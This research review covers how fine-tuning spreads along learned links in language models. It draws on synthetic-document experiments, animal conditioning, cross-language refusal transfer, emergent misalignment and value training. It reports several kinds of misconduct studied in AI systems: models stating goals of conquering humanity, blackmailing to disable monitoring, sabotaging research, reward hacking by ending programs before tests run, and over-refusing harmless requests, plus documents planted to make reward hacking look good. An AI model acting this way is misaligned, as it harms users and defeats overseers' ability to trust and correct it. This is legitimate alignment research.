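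Gemini also wrote ten test questions for each behavior, and the models answered each question ten times. Another Gemini model judged whether the answers showed the behavior. For comparison, the researchers tested copies that had received only the documents, only the examples, or neither.

None of these comparison copies showed the linked behavior. The copies trained on both the documents and the examples showed it in 23 to 93 percent of their answers, depending on the character and the model. Qwen's rate was at least 49 percent for every character. When GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 judged the same answers, both found a range of 25 to 93 percent, so the result does not depend on one lenient judge.

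The linked behavior could be much worse than the trained one. A model trained only on harmless answers about its interest in quantum research began to state that its ultimate goal was to subjugate humanity. Testing the model before this training would not have revealed the problem. The model stated this goal only when asked about its goals, and the researchers did not test whether it would act on it.

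For Acaciawl and Quanquer, the ten test questions were rewordings of a single question, such as what the model's favorite tree is. A high rate shows that the model usually gave the linked answer to that question, but it doesn't show how widely the disposition would appear in other situations. The reported margins of error cover only repeated answers from one trained model, and another training run might have given a different rate.

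The design includes three of the four steps of the test used with people. The documents train the links, the examples train a function, and the final questions check for an untrained function. The study does not report the remaining step, asking the model before fine-tuning which tree Acaciawl prefers. When the linked behavior appeared in only 23 percent of answers, the model may have learned the link poorly, or learned it well but seldom acted on it.

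Another difference from most of the human experiments is that the response itself changes. In those experiments, the same response spreads from one item to another, as when someone who fears one shape comes to fear a second. Here, a model that has learned to name an owl begins to name a tree, and the two answers are linked only because the same character gives both.

### Training on a similar behavior

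A response can seem to transfer through a trained link when something else caused the transfer. *Mediated Generalization and Stimulus Equivalence* describes an example from 1935, in which Walter Shipley trained students to wink at a buzzer and at a flash of light by pairing each with a tap on the cheek. He then paired the flash with a shock to the finger, which made them pull the finger back. Six of the ten students also pulled it back at the buzzer, but so did seven of ten in a comparison group that had never had the flash paired with a tap. Shipley proposed that the shock itself made people wink, and that the wink then connected the buzzer with the finger movement.

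Acaciawl's two behaviors could share a response of this kind, because both require the model to state a firm favorite. Training on owls might make the model more likely to state favorites in general, and it would then name the tree it had read so much about. To test this, the researchers trained the Qwen models that had read the documents to answer the same questions in other ways. The models learned these alternative behaviors perfectly, but the linked behavior rarely appeared.

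| Character | Behavior trained instead | Answers showing the linked behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | Preferring cats | 0% |
| Acaciawl | Preferring eagles | 9% |
| Quanquer | Interest in artificial intelligence | 0% |
| Quanquer | Interest in chemistry | 10% |
| Ducky | Explaining science like Mickey Mouse | 4% |
| Ducky | Explaining science like a classroom teacher | 0% |

These low rates make it unlikely that any further training would have produced the linked behavior. For Acaciawl, though, the documents may partly explain the low rate. The researchers had instructed Gemini to convey that anyone who prefers an animal other than the owl also prefers a tree other than the acacia. A model that had learned this might avoid the acacia after training on eagles or cats.

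Quanquer's instructions included a weaker contrast, that ordinary AI assistants have no lasting interest in quantum research. Ducky's instructions included no contrast, so its rates of 4 and 0 percent are the best evidence that the effect depends on which behavior is trained.

### Training in the opposite direction

The researchers also trained Qwen on each linked behavior and looked for the original one. A model trained to prefer acacias named the owl in all of its answers. One trained to want to conquer humanity expressed an interest in quantum research in 97 percent of its answers. But a model trained to discourage friendships never explained science like a rubber duck.

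The first two results look like symmetry, but the reversal curse might not have prevented them, because Gemini could mention a character's behaviors in either order.

The instructions for Acaciawl went further and gave the relation in both directions. Under one instruction, anyone whose favorite animal is not the owl has no particular preference among trees, so anyone who prefers the acacia must also prefer the owl, which is what the reverse test measured. Under another, anyone whose favorite tree is not the acacia has no favorite animal, which implies the forward result. The model still had to apply these statements to its own answers, but it did not have to derive the reverse relation from a one-way link.

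In Quanquer's documents, the alien studies quantum mechanics because it believes this is the only way to conquer humanity. A model that has adopted the goal of conquering humanity could therefore become interested in quantum mechanics through ordinary reasoning about means and ends.

Ducky's documents were supposed to describe its two behaviors without making either one a sign of the other or a reason for it. The researchers suggest that training on many answers in serious, plain prose may instead have caused the failure, by moving the model away from the playful voice of a rubber duck. One such answer recommends that a user end a friendship with a best friend who is spreading rumors.

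This is plausible because a voice can affect any answer, whereas an answer about a favorite tree does not conflict with liking owls. It would also explain why the forward direction worked, since the judge counted any answer that urged the user to give up a friend for the model, whatever its voice. But the researchers did not test this explanation, and the missing reason or two-way statement could also have caused the failure. They could test it by giving Ducky a habit that does not affect its style, such as recommending a particular book, and leaving the rest of the documents unchanged. If training against friendships still failed to produce the habit, a conflict of style could not be the reason.

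### A third behavior

The earlier documents described the trained behavior and the linked behavior together. To test whether training one behavior could also produce another that no document had paired with it, the researchers added 1,000 documents per character. These paired the linked behavior with a third one, without naming the character. The researchers then trained Qwen on the original behavior alone.

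| Trained | Described with it | Never described with it | Rate of the third behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring owls | Preferring acacias | Preferring the city of Gumi | 100% |
| Interest in quantum research | Wanting to conquer humanity | Wanting a Dyson sphere, a structure that encloses a star, around Polaris | 71% |
| Rubber-duck voice | Discouraging friendships | Recommending whisky as a birthday present for classmates | 64% |

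The third behavior never appeared after training on the documents alone or the examples alone. A Gemini model checked all 8,098 documents, including the ordinary web text, and found none that described the trained and third behaviors together. This makes it hard to attribute the result to documents that pair the two directly, which was a possible explanation for some successes on two-step factual questions.

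This is close to what is called transitivity in people. The models did far better than those that failed to work out where Russ's spouse was born after learning the two facts separately. One difference is that these models did not have to retrieve one name through another. Training also repeated the first behavior 1,000 times, which may have made the other two more likely before anyone asked about them.

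The documents supplied all the links in the direction the test required. For Gumi, they also supplied the reverse, because Gemini was instructed to describe each preference as a marker of the other. For Polaris and the whisky, the instructions mostly presented the behavior as following from the motive. The alien believes a Dyson sphere will help it rule humanity, and the companion recommends whisky to cause trouble between the user and a friend. The two-way description may be why Gumi reached 100 percent, but naming a favorite city is also easier to elicit. The study does not report the most demanding test, training the third behavior and looking for the first.

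### Prompts, steering and unlearning

The linked behavior could appear without any fine-tuning on examples. Qwen models that had read the documents often showed both behaviors when the researchers instructed them to show the first. The first column of the table gives the average over three wordings of the instruction. The other columns come from experiments with activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes.

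| Character | Instruction in the prompt | Steering, best setting | Steering with overlap removed, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | 56% | 60% | 70% |
| Quanquer | 47% | 90% | 80% |
| Ducky | 45% | 70% | 60% |

The results varied with the wording of the instruction. One version for Quanquer brought out the goal of conquest in 62 percent of answers, and another in only 21 percent. All three versions for Ducky called the model a "companion", which may have hinted at the linked behavior. But models that had not been given the documents never showed any of the linked behaviors in response to these instructions, so the word was not enough by itself.

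To steer a model toward owls, the researchers averaged its internal activity over answers that expressed a love of owls and subtracted the average over answers that did not. They then added a multiple of the difference, a list of numbers called a steering vector, to one layer as the model wrote. If the vector for owls happened to resemble the vector for acacias, steering toward one would also steer toward the other. The researchers therefore removed the overlap. If *t* is the vector for the trained behavior and *u* the vector for the linked one, they used

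*t* − (*t*·*u* / *u*·*u*) *u*,

which has no component in the direction of *u*. The linked behavior still appeared, so a simple overlap between the vectors cannot fully explain it.

The steering figures are the highest rates from a search over 32 layers and several strengths, with only ten answers at each setting, so they are higher than the typical effect. But steering never produced the linked behavior in a model that had not been given the documents, at any setting the researchers tried.

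*Story Imprinting* (2026) provides better-controlled evidence about the effect of prompts, using a larger model, Kimi-K2.6. The training data included 4,000 stories about helpful characters and 4,000 about dismissive ones. When told not to do something, the helpful characters abruptly began talking about bees, and the dismissive ones about crows. In ordinary conversations after training, the model showed the bee quirk about 50 percent of the time and the crow quirk about 10 percent of the time. When a prompt made the model dismissive, the crow quirk became more common than the bee quirk.

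The researchers also made a version of the stories with the bees and crows swapped, and trained the model twice on each version. A general tendency to talk about bees therefore cannot explain the result, and a single lucky training run probably doesn't either. In another experiment, one type of character was sarcastic, wrote in lists and ended replies in French. The more of these features the researchers requested in a prompt, the more often that character's quirk tended to appear. However, the stories showed each quirk in dialogue, so the model was trained on examples of the behavior as well as on information about who did it.

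A link can also come from training the two behaviors together, as in a forum post titled *engineering the generalisation landscape of llms*. Its author trained a small Qwen model to love owls whenever an added set of weights made it write in capital letters. The love of owls later appeared when examples, steering or newly trained weights made the model write in capitals, but not strongly when a prompt asked for them. The model was not rewarded for either behavior alone during this step. Training joined the two directly, so the model did not have to derive the link. Instructions in the prompt did work after training on documents, so the two methods may create different kinds of link.

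Finally, *Behavioral Couplings* tested a way to remove the linked behavior before it could appear. The Qwen models that had read the documents were trained to make 1,000 answers showing the linked behavior less probable. Later fine-tuning still produced the first behavior in at least 98 percent of answers, but the linked behavior stayed at zero. This method works only if the developer already knows which behavior to remove. It may also have left the link intact, because it trained the models directly against the answers that the test counted.

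### Sounds that mean nothing yet

Animal researchers have long used a similar order of training. In sensory preconditioning, described in *How common is a common error term?* (Todd and Holmes, 2022), researchers first present an animal with two neutral cues together. They then pair one cue with something that matters, such as food, and test the animal with the other. In the couplings experiments, the documents likewise linked two behaviors before the model showed either.

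Sadacca, Wied and colleagues (2018), in *Orbitofrontal neurons signal sensory associations underlying model-based inference*, used this procedure with 21 rats. The rats first heard sound A followed by sound B, and sound C followed by sound D, without any reward. Over the next six days, B came with food and D did not. In the final test, the rats spent more time at the food cup during A than during C, although neither sound had come with food. The difference was modest, and 14 of the 21 rats showed it. The rats had heard C as part of a pair too, so familiarity could not explain their response to A.

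The rats' behavior did not reveal the links at first, just as the models' answers did not after training on the documents alone. But Sadacca and colleagues recorded from neurons at the front of the brain and found signs of the links before any food had appeared. Neurons that responded strongly to A tended to respond strongly to B as well, with a correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.16 for B and C, which had not been paired. Some of this similarity could have arisen because the rats heard A and B in quick succession, but the pattern became more consistent on the second day. Researchers could look for comparable changes inside a language model after training it on the documents, without waiting for a behavior to appear.

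Todd and Holmes report evidence for two explanations of the response to A. During the test, A may bring B to mind, which then brings food to mind. Alternatively, B may have brought A to mind while B was being paired with food.

The same two explanations could apply to a model trained on owls. When someone asks about trees, the model might arrive at the acacia through the character, or training on owls might already have strengthened the acacia answer. The prompting experiments show that this strengthening isn't necessary for the effect, because an instruction changes no weights, but they don't rule out that it contributes.

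An extinction experiment could help explain the third behavior. According to *Higher-Order Conditioning and Dopamine*, if a light and a tone have been linked and the tone then signals food, extinguishing the response to the tone also removes the response to the light. Researchers could similarly train a model on owls until it names Gumi, then remove only its preference for acacias. If the model also stopped naming Gumi, its preference for Gumi probably still depended on the one for acacias; otherwise, the model had probably come to favor Gumi separately.

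Another check would be to have the model practice the answers about owls before it reads about Acaciawl, so that the practice could not strengthen the acacia through the link. *Understanding Associative Learning Through Higher-Order Conditioning* explains that animal researchers use this order in second-order conditioning.

Animal experiments also show why a response in the reverse direction is hard to interpret. In backward sensory preconditioning, rats hear A before B, then learn that A signals something important, and are tested with B. *Simultaneous learning of directional and non-directional stimulus relations in baboons (Papio papio)* describes two studies in which rats responded to B. One team proposed that the rats had learned when each event occurred relative to the others, and the other proposed that A had brought B to mind during the later training. Neither team concluded that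 the rats had formed a link from B back to A.

This kind of transfer may occur only when people know about the links. Arunkumar, Rothermund and Giesen (2024), in *One Link to Link Them All*, first linked pairs of stimuli and then taught people a voluntary response to one member of each pair. The other member could also activate the response, but this depended on whether people were aware of the trained relations. This is a further reason to ask a model about the links before testing its behavior.

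### A stricter test

A stricter version of the couplings experiment would control the order in which every sentence mentions the two behaviors. Suppose an invented character, Morrin, ends each answer with the nonsense word "selk" and always gives examples in groups of seven. Every document would mention "selk" before the groups of seven. None would call one habit a marker of the other, give a reason for the connection or describe what other characters lack. Training a model to write "selk" would test the forward direction, and training it to use groups of seven would test the reverse. If Morrin is the only character with either habit, each habit is good evidence of the other, so a learner that can use links both ways should pass both tests.

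Using meaningless habits would reduce the influence of the model's earlier training. Researchers would train a second copy on the same documents, but with the habits exchanged among the characters so that "selk" went with groups of four. They would then train both copies identically on "selk", after which the first should begin using groups of seven and the second groups of four. They would also need to repeat the training several times, question each model beforehand to check what it had learned about Morrin, and test the habits in many kinds of conversation.

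Even this version would test only whether two behaviors go together. The human experiments on transformation of function suggest a harder test. The documents could state that another character, Pell, always gives longer lists than Morrin, without mentioning numbers. The researchers would train the model to give four examples when answering as Morrin, then ask it to answer as Pell. A model that had merely associated the two characters would give four examples, while one that had used the relation would give more than four.

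A relation can also make a behavior less likely. Todd and Holmes describe an experiment by Espinet and colleagues in which rats heard a tone followed by a noise, except when a light accompanied the tone. After the noise had become a signal for food, these rats were slower than a comparison group to learn that the light could also signal food. The light also weakened their response to another food signal more than it did in the comparison group. The rats had apparently learned that the light meant no noise, and this affected how they responded to the light once the noise signaled food.

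The equivalent for a model would be documents about a character that has one habit but never shows another. Training the model to have the first habit should then make the second rarer. The second habit would have to be fairly common to begin with, unlike the behaviors of Acaciawl, Quanquer and Ducky, which started at zero.

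## Value training and the associations a model already has

In the experiments with invented characters, researchers wrote the documents that linked the behaviors. A model learns far more associations in pretraining, and it is these that developers depend on when they train values. Developers can show a model only a small sample of the situations it will meet, so they need it to extend honesty or caution to the rest.

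Many experiments measure only how many untrained situations a behavior spreads to. To test for transfer along a derived relation, researchers also have to choose the relation beforehand and show that the behavior follows it instead of spreading to everything.

### From one language to another

Translation is a relation that researchers don't need to teach. A sentence and its translation mean the same thing, so a model that refuses a request in English should also refuse it in Slovenian.

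Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested this in 12 European languages. They started with two Llama 3.1 models that other developers had altered to stop them from refusing. They trained both on 2,889 English examples using preference training, which makes the better of two answers more probable and the worse one less probable. The average rate of harmful answers across all 12 languages then fell from 59.4 to 2.5 percent in the model with 8 billion weights, and from 67.9 to 5.1 percent in the model with 70 billion.

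Results in some languages were much worse than the average. The larger model still gave harmful answers to 19.8 percent of the Slovenian requests. Training on all 12 languages reduced this to 1.5 percent, but used 12 times as many examples.

The researchers also trained the smaller model on one language at a time. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers in six of the languages.

| Training language | English | Spanish | Portuguese | Polish | Czech | Latvian |
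|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7 | 73.5 | 70.2 | 79.0 | 58.8 | 53.9 |
| English | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 6.2 |
| Spanish | 6.6 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 23.8 |
| Polish | 12.0 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 3.4 | 5.6 | 19.6 |
| Latvian | 35.0 | 26.1 | 22.1 | 33.0 | 23.9 | 8.1 |

The transfer was not symmetrical, even though having the same meaning is a symmetrical relation. Training in English nearly eliminated harmful answers in Latvian, while training in Latvian only halved them in English. Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that safety transfers better between related languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese. But training in English worked better for Czech than training in Polish did, so relatedness was not the main factor.

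The smaller model's results may exaggerate the transfer. After English training, it often stopped answering in the language of the question, and a refusal in the wrong language still counted as safe. The larger model almost always used the right language, so its results are better evidence. However, both models had learned to refuse before other developers altered them, so the English examples may have restored a tendency to refuse that already covered several languages.

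An older experiment largely avoids this problem. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained several models to prefer less toxic text, using only English examples. One was mGPT, a small multilingual model that had only been pretrained. The researchers gave it prompts likely to lead to abusive text and sampled 25 continuations of each. Averaged over 17 languages, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 46.8 percent before training to 3.9 percent after. The rate fell less in Llama 3 8B, from 64.2 to 20.1 percent, perhaps because the researchers trained far fewer weights in the larger models.

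Li and colleagues also found a likely reason for the transfer. Using English text, they identified 36 of mGPT's nearly 200,000 neurons, or internal units, that promoted toxic words. These neurons promoted words with similar meanings in several languages and responded to toxic prompts in many languages. When the researchers directly reduced the neurons' activity, the average toxicity score across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032. The English training had also made these neurons less active in all the languages.

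A Spanish sentence and its English translation already activated the same neurons. Training changed how those neurons responded, so the model didn't have to translate the Spanish sentence into English. This is similar to acquired equivalence in pigeons.

The researchers could partly predict which languages would benefit by measuring how well mGPT's internal activity matched sentences with their English translations. Toxicity fell more in languages with better matches, with a correlation of 0.73. A model that had become milder in general would not necessarily show this pattern, so the correlation is some evidence that the behavior followed the relation between translations. But the languages with the least transfer, such as Hindi and Korean, also had little text in mGPT's pretraining, which could have limited the transfer for other reasons.

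Training in more languages may help safety transfer to new ones. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, found that multilingual safety training improved safety almost as much in languages left out of training as in those included. This is an easier test of transfer than training only in English, because a new language is more likely to resemble one of the trained ones.

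Opinions and moral judgments also seem to transfer between languages, though the evidence is weaker. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) trained two small models to take positions on policy issues. Their opinions shifted in all five languages tested, with no significant differences between languages on most issues. *MET* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on moral reasoning in one language at a time. Training in Korean or Hindi, which have similar word order, improved the score in the other by 2.1 points. Training in Korean or Chinese, which the study treats as culturally similar, hardly improved the score in the other. This suggests that linguistic similarity matters more than cultural similarity, but such small differences could be due to chance.

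Training in English can also weaken a value in other languages. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) started with a model that had been taught compassion. After the model was fine-tuned on general helpful answers in English, its compassion scores fell in most of the other languages tested. In Portuguese, for example, the score fell from 61.9 to 18.7 percent, although each language had only three to ten questions. Fine-tuning on English programming tasks did not have this effect, so training in English was not enough by itself to cause the decline.

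Training on English data can improve a model's results in another language without improving its results in English. *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025) used English data to train models on the values of different cultures, then asked them survey questions in those cultures' languages. One Qwen model improved by 1.43 percent on one measure in those languages but did not improve in English.

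### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model on one narrow task can change how it behaves in many others. Jan Betley and other researchers reported the best-known example in 2025. Models trained to write code with security flaws also behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

Emergent misalignment shows that trained behavior can spread widely, but not that it spreads along a particular relation. The spread is also uneven. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity on test questions before narrow training to predict how badly it would answer them afterward. What the model had already learned therefore seems to influence where the bad behavior appears. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), bad behavior spread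 less between subjects when the model had learned the task less well. This might be because a model handles a well-learned task similarly across subjects.

Some of the evidence may depend on superficial features of the training data. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to such features. Models also seemed to recover quickly when retrained on good behavior, but most of this apparent recovery disappeared when the researchers controlled for answer length.

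Narrow training can have broad effects even when it doesn't involve bad behavior. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which it answered requests for a bird species with a name used in the 19th century but not today. The model then acted as if it were living in that century. It described the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and said the United States had 38 states. When the researchers trained it to use the former German names of cities now in Poland or the Czech Republic, it acted as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s.

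These results come closer to testing a relation, because each kind of name produced behavior that fit its own period, which general drift would not explain. However, 19th-century books contain both the old bird names and the attitudes of the time, so the model may have learned to associate them directly in pretraining. The researchers suggest that the model adopted a 19th-century persona.

Another of their experiments is a better test of derivation. They trained the model to act like a particular US president when it saw a string of digits. For example, "57201609" contains the number 16, so the model had to act like Abraham Lincoln, the 16th president. They then tested the model on strings for presidents they had left out of training. Some training runs went from chance to perfect accuracy on these, while others failed. To succeed, a model had to find the number in the string and combine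 it with the order of the presidents, which it knew from pretraining. Because the digits around the number were random, the model is very unlikely to have memorized an association between the string and the right president.

A relation can also reverse a trained behavior. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to have the goals of the Terminator in the later films, where he protects people. When a prompt set the year to 1984, the year of the first film, the model adopted the goals of that film's murderous Terminator. Neither the year nor those goals had appeared in the fine-tuning data. The year worked like the cues in human experiments that determine which of an item's functions apply. If the trained behavior had simply spread, the model should have remained benevolent.

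### Sports teams and politics

Knowing that two things are associated is not always enough to predict how training on one will affect the other. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-32B on answers to a question about their favorite sports team. One copy learned from 99 examples naming teams from the American South, and the other from 98 naming teams from coastal states. Terry expected the Southern copy to become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal.

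The models answered nine political questions, chosen in advance, with a number from 0 to 9. Both copies' answers differed considerably from the original model's but usually resembled each other. For example, the original rated its support for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, at 5, while both copies often rated theirs at 0. Both copies sometimes rated their support for gay marriage at 1, although the original almost always rated its support at 9. Neither copy became consistently more liberal or conservative.

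The coastal copy also sometimes opposed gay marriage, so the Southern teams were not necessary for this change. If Terry had trained only the Southern copy, its opposition would have looked like the expected result.

Terry suggests that both copies may have learned to express opinions, which the original model usually avoided. They had also become less coherent, and sometimes contradicted their ratings or wrote nonsense when asked to explain them. One explanation of a rating on abortion was "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". The training data may have contributed to the wider range of ratings, because it contained about a hundred different answers to the same question.

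The experiment does not rule out the transfer of political values through regional associations. For transfer to occur, Qwen had to connect a team with its region and the region with its politics, and the study did not test whether it made those connections. A favorite team is also weak evidence of a person's politics, since people of all political views support teams in both regions.

Another experiment by Betley and colleagues succeeded with a similar pair of connections. They trained GPT-4.1 to name only Israeli foods when asked for a dish, and it began to give pro-Israel answers to political questions. The model's internal activity related to Israel in general became stronger, but its activity related to Israeli food did not. The connection may have been easier to make than with teams from many states because all the foods were associated with one country. The two experiments also used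 different models.

Training a model on political opinions about one subject can shift its opinions on others in a predictable direction. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on either left-leaning or right-leaning answers about economics. Its views on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste moved in the matching direction. The two kinds of training had opposite effects, so a general willingness to express opinions can't explain the result.

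Putting the economics examples in the prompt shifted the model's views in the same directions as fine-tuning did, but fine-tuning shifted them further, and the model even endorsed political violence. The matching directions are good evidence that the change followed a political association the model already had. They aren't evidence of a logically derived relation, because a view on taxes doesn't entail a view on prisons. The model may have learned from pretraining text that people who hold one view often hold the other.

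### Refusals that spread by resemblance

A trained behavior can also spread from one request to another because the two are similar. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied this in models trained to refuse harmful requests. They use "refusal trigger" to mean harmless wording or content that a model has come to associate with refusal.

One harmful training request asked how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office. The researchers turned it into a harmless request about retrieving the documents legally and securely, then reworded that three times, moving further from the original. The last version asked how to obtain documents safely from an office. The table shows the percentage of such harmless requests that a Llama 3 model refused.

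| Request | Before training | After training on refusals only | After training on refusals and helpful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless version of a training request | 3.6 | 100 | 71.4 |
| Slightly reworded | 3.2 | 100 | 70.6 |
| Moderately reworded | 3.2 | 99.6 | 64.3 |
| Heavily reworded | 2.0 | 96.4 | 45.4 |

In the last column, refusals became less common as the requests grew less similar to the harmful originals. The harmless requests that a Llama 2 model refused also produced internal activity more like that of the refusal triggers than the requests it answered did. Transfer through this kind of similarity does not require a derived relation.

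Resemblance to harmful requests cannot account for all the refusals. After training on harmful requests and about 22,000 ordinary examples of helpful answers, the Llama 3 model refused 95.8 percent of grade-school math problems, which have little in common with harmful requests. It had apparently become likely to refuse almost anything. Without the math results, researchers could easily have mistaken this for transfer through shared wording. When Xue and colleagues replaced the ordinary examples with helpful answers to 248 harmless requests based on the refusal triggers, the model refused only 1 percent of the math problems. But it also complied with more harmful requests, and its compliance rate on one test rose from 1.4 to 8 percent.

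### Teaching a model why

Developers usually want good behavior to extend well beyond a few similar requests. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, examined which kinds of training achieve this in Anthropic's models. Their main tests put a model in charge of a task in a fictional organization, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime to achieve its goals. The table shows the average rate of such behavior in Claude Sonnet 4 after different kinds of training.

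| Training examples | Amount of training text | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Good behavior in cases like the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar cases, with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More cases with ethical reasoning | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

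The good behavior was the same in the second and third rows, but the examples in the third included more explanation of why the model acted as it did. In the advice examples, a user faced a dilemma and the model only gave advice, whereas in the tests the model had to act for itself. Yet 3 million tokens of advice worked about as well as 85 million tokens of cases like the tests.

The quality of the advice mattered more than its subject. In the successful version, Claude revised each answer to follow its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. When the training used discussions of ethical dilemmas without this revision, the rate of misconduct was 19 percent, close to the 22 percent without any of this training.

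The models also went through a broader automated audit with different situations. Training on cases similar to the original tests improved scores on those tests but did not reduce misbehavior in the audit. The model trained on advice did best overall on the audit's main measure of misbehavior. A developer who looked only at the original tests could have overestimated how much training on similar cases had changed the model.

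Training on documents about principles also had a broad effect. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories of AI systems behaving well. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent, even though the stories did not focus on blackmail. In separate experiments with smaller models, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

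Small changes to the training setting can also matter. The team added tool descriptions to ordinary conversations in which the model learned to avoid harmful behavior. The model never needed the tools, but it improved faster on tests in which it acted as an agent. Some of the transfer may therefore depend on how closely the training resembles the test, even when the requests differ.

All these results measure how broadly the effects of training spread. The advice experiment included a useful comparison, in which training on poorly revised advice about the same kinds of dilemmas had little effect. But the experiment did not vary a relation between advice and action, so it does not show whether the model derived "I should not do this" from "you should not do this". The model may instead have become more cautious in many situations.

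Developers cannot assume that training will transfer broadly. Writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, Lindsey (2026) said in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a general assessment, not a measurement, but it agrees with the results of training on cases like the tests.

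Other results are more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also reduced these problems on a benchmark the agents had not used and in longer conversations. Because these were new tests of the same problems, they show that a correction can carry over to new situations, but not that it transfers from one behavior to a related one.

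*Teaching Claude Why* also contains some evidence about the relation between a model and its name. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the prompt called it Claude than when the prompt used another name. After training on the constitution documents, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think. Kutasov and colleagues found this difference even in Claude Opus 4.5. The difference is closer to a test of a derived relation than the fall in blackmail is, because a model can describe Claude's values from the documents alone, but has to connect "you" with "Claude" to apply them to itself.

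## Value training and associations added by documents

Developers who cannot rely on a model's existing associations may be able to add the ones they need. Suppose a developer wants honesty training to also make a model report its own mistakes. They could first train the model on documents stating that honest assistants report their mistakes, then train honesty alone. This order of training worked with Acaciawl and the other invented characters, but their behaviors had no obvious connection beforehand. Real values already have many associations, and some may conflict with the documents.

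### How researchers make the documents

Synthetic document training begins with a description of a world in which the chosen claims are true. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, used it to present reward hacking as good behavior, in five steps:

1. With help from Claude Opus 4.6, they described a world in which developers had come to see reward hacking as useful. They then extracted key facts, such as that a book from 2031 had made it central to building safe AI.
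2. For each fact, Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed types of document that might mention it, such as a historical overview.
3. For each type, it suggested particular documents, such as an essay in *Scientific American* for general readers.
4. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the documents. The essay had an invented author, a date of April 2035 and the title "When We Learned to Love the Hack".
5. The researchers mixed the documents with an equal number of ordinary pretraining texts and trained a model to predict the next token.

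This produced about 56,000 documents totaling 200 million tokens. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a similar procedure with 11 facts, 75 types of document per fact and 40 ideas per type, for a total of 33,000 ideas. Each idea became between one and ten documents. Varied wording had also helped GPT-3 act on the descriptions of invented chatbots.

Models can use what they learn this way in other tasks. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model on 24 false facts, including that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. When the model estimated a bakery's maintenance budget, it accounted for the higher temperature. It also held to the false facts when another model argued against them. Facts that contradicted basic knowledge about the world were more fragile. *Believe It or Not* also reports that documents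 worked best when they stated the fact directly and agreed with one another, and that their realism mattered much less.

These tests show whether a model has taken in a claim, but not whether the claim will change the effects of later training.

### Approval of reward hacking

Hu and colleagues had found that documents can change how often a model reward-hacks. Jose and Stastny asked whether documents could also change how a model behaves elsewhere after it learns to hack. Learning to hack in reinforcement learning can make a model broadly misaligned, a form of emergent misalignment. A likely reason is that pretraining text associates cheating with other bad behavior. If documents could break that association, a model might learn to hack without behaving worse elsewhere.

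The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on their documents and then checked whether it had accepted the claim. It approved of reward hacking more than the original model did, even after being warned in a prompt that its recent training had included something false. It also rated examples of reward hacking from its own training more favorably.

The reinforcement learning used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so an honest solution would fail. A model could pass by ending its program before the tests ran or by copying the expected answers into its code. The prompt described both tricks. By the end of training, the models that had learned to hack did so almost every time, whether or not they had been trained on the documents.

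Jose and Stastny then averaged ten measures of misalignment. Eight came from conversations in which another model tried to bring out bad behavior, and two came from scenarios in which the model could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague for breaking the law. The five runs without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36, while the four runs with them scored between 0.37 and 0.55, so the documents had made misalignment worse.

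Part of this difference existed before the models learned to hack. In the blackmail scenario, which the table omits, the documents alone raised misconduct from almost zero to about 90 percent, and the researchers could not explain why.

| Documents | Score before reinforcement learning | Score after learning to hack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.265 | 0.298 |
| Approving of reward hacking | 0.298 | 0.432 |

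Learning to hack raised the score by 0.033 without the documents and by 0.134 with them. When the researchers removed the loopholes from the programming problems, reinforcement learning raised the score of the model with the documents only to 0.334, so most of that model's increase came from learning to hack.

Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the association between reward hacking and misalignment. This is plausible because a text defending hacking against the charge of misalignment has to mention both. Researchers could test this by training another copy of the model on documents that discuss reward hacking without approving of it.

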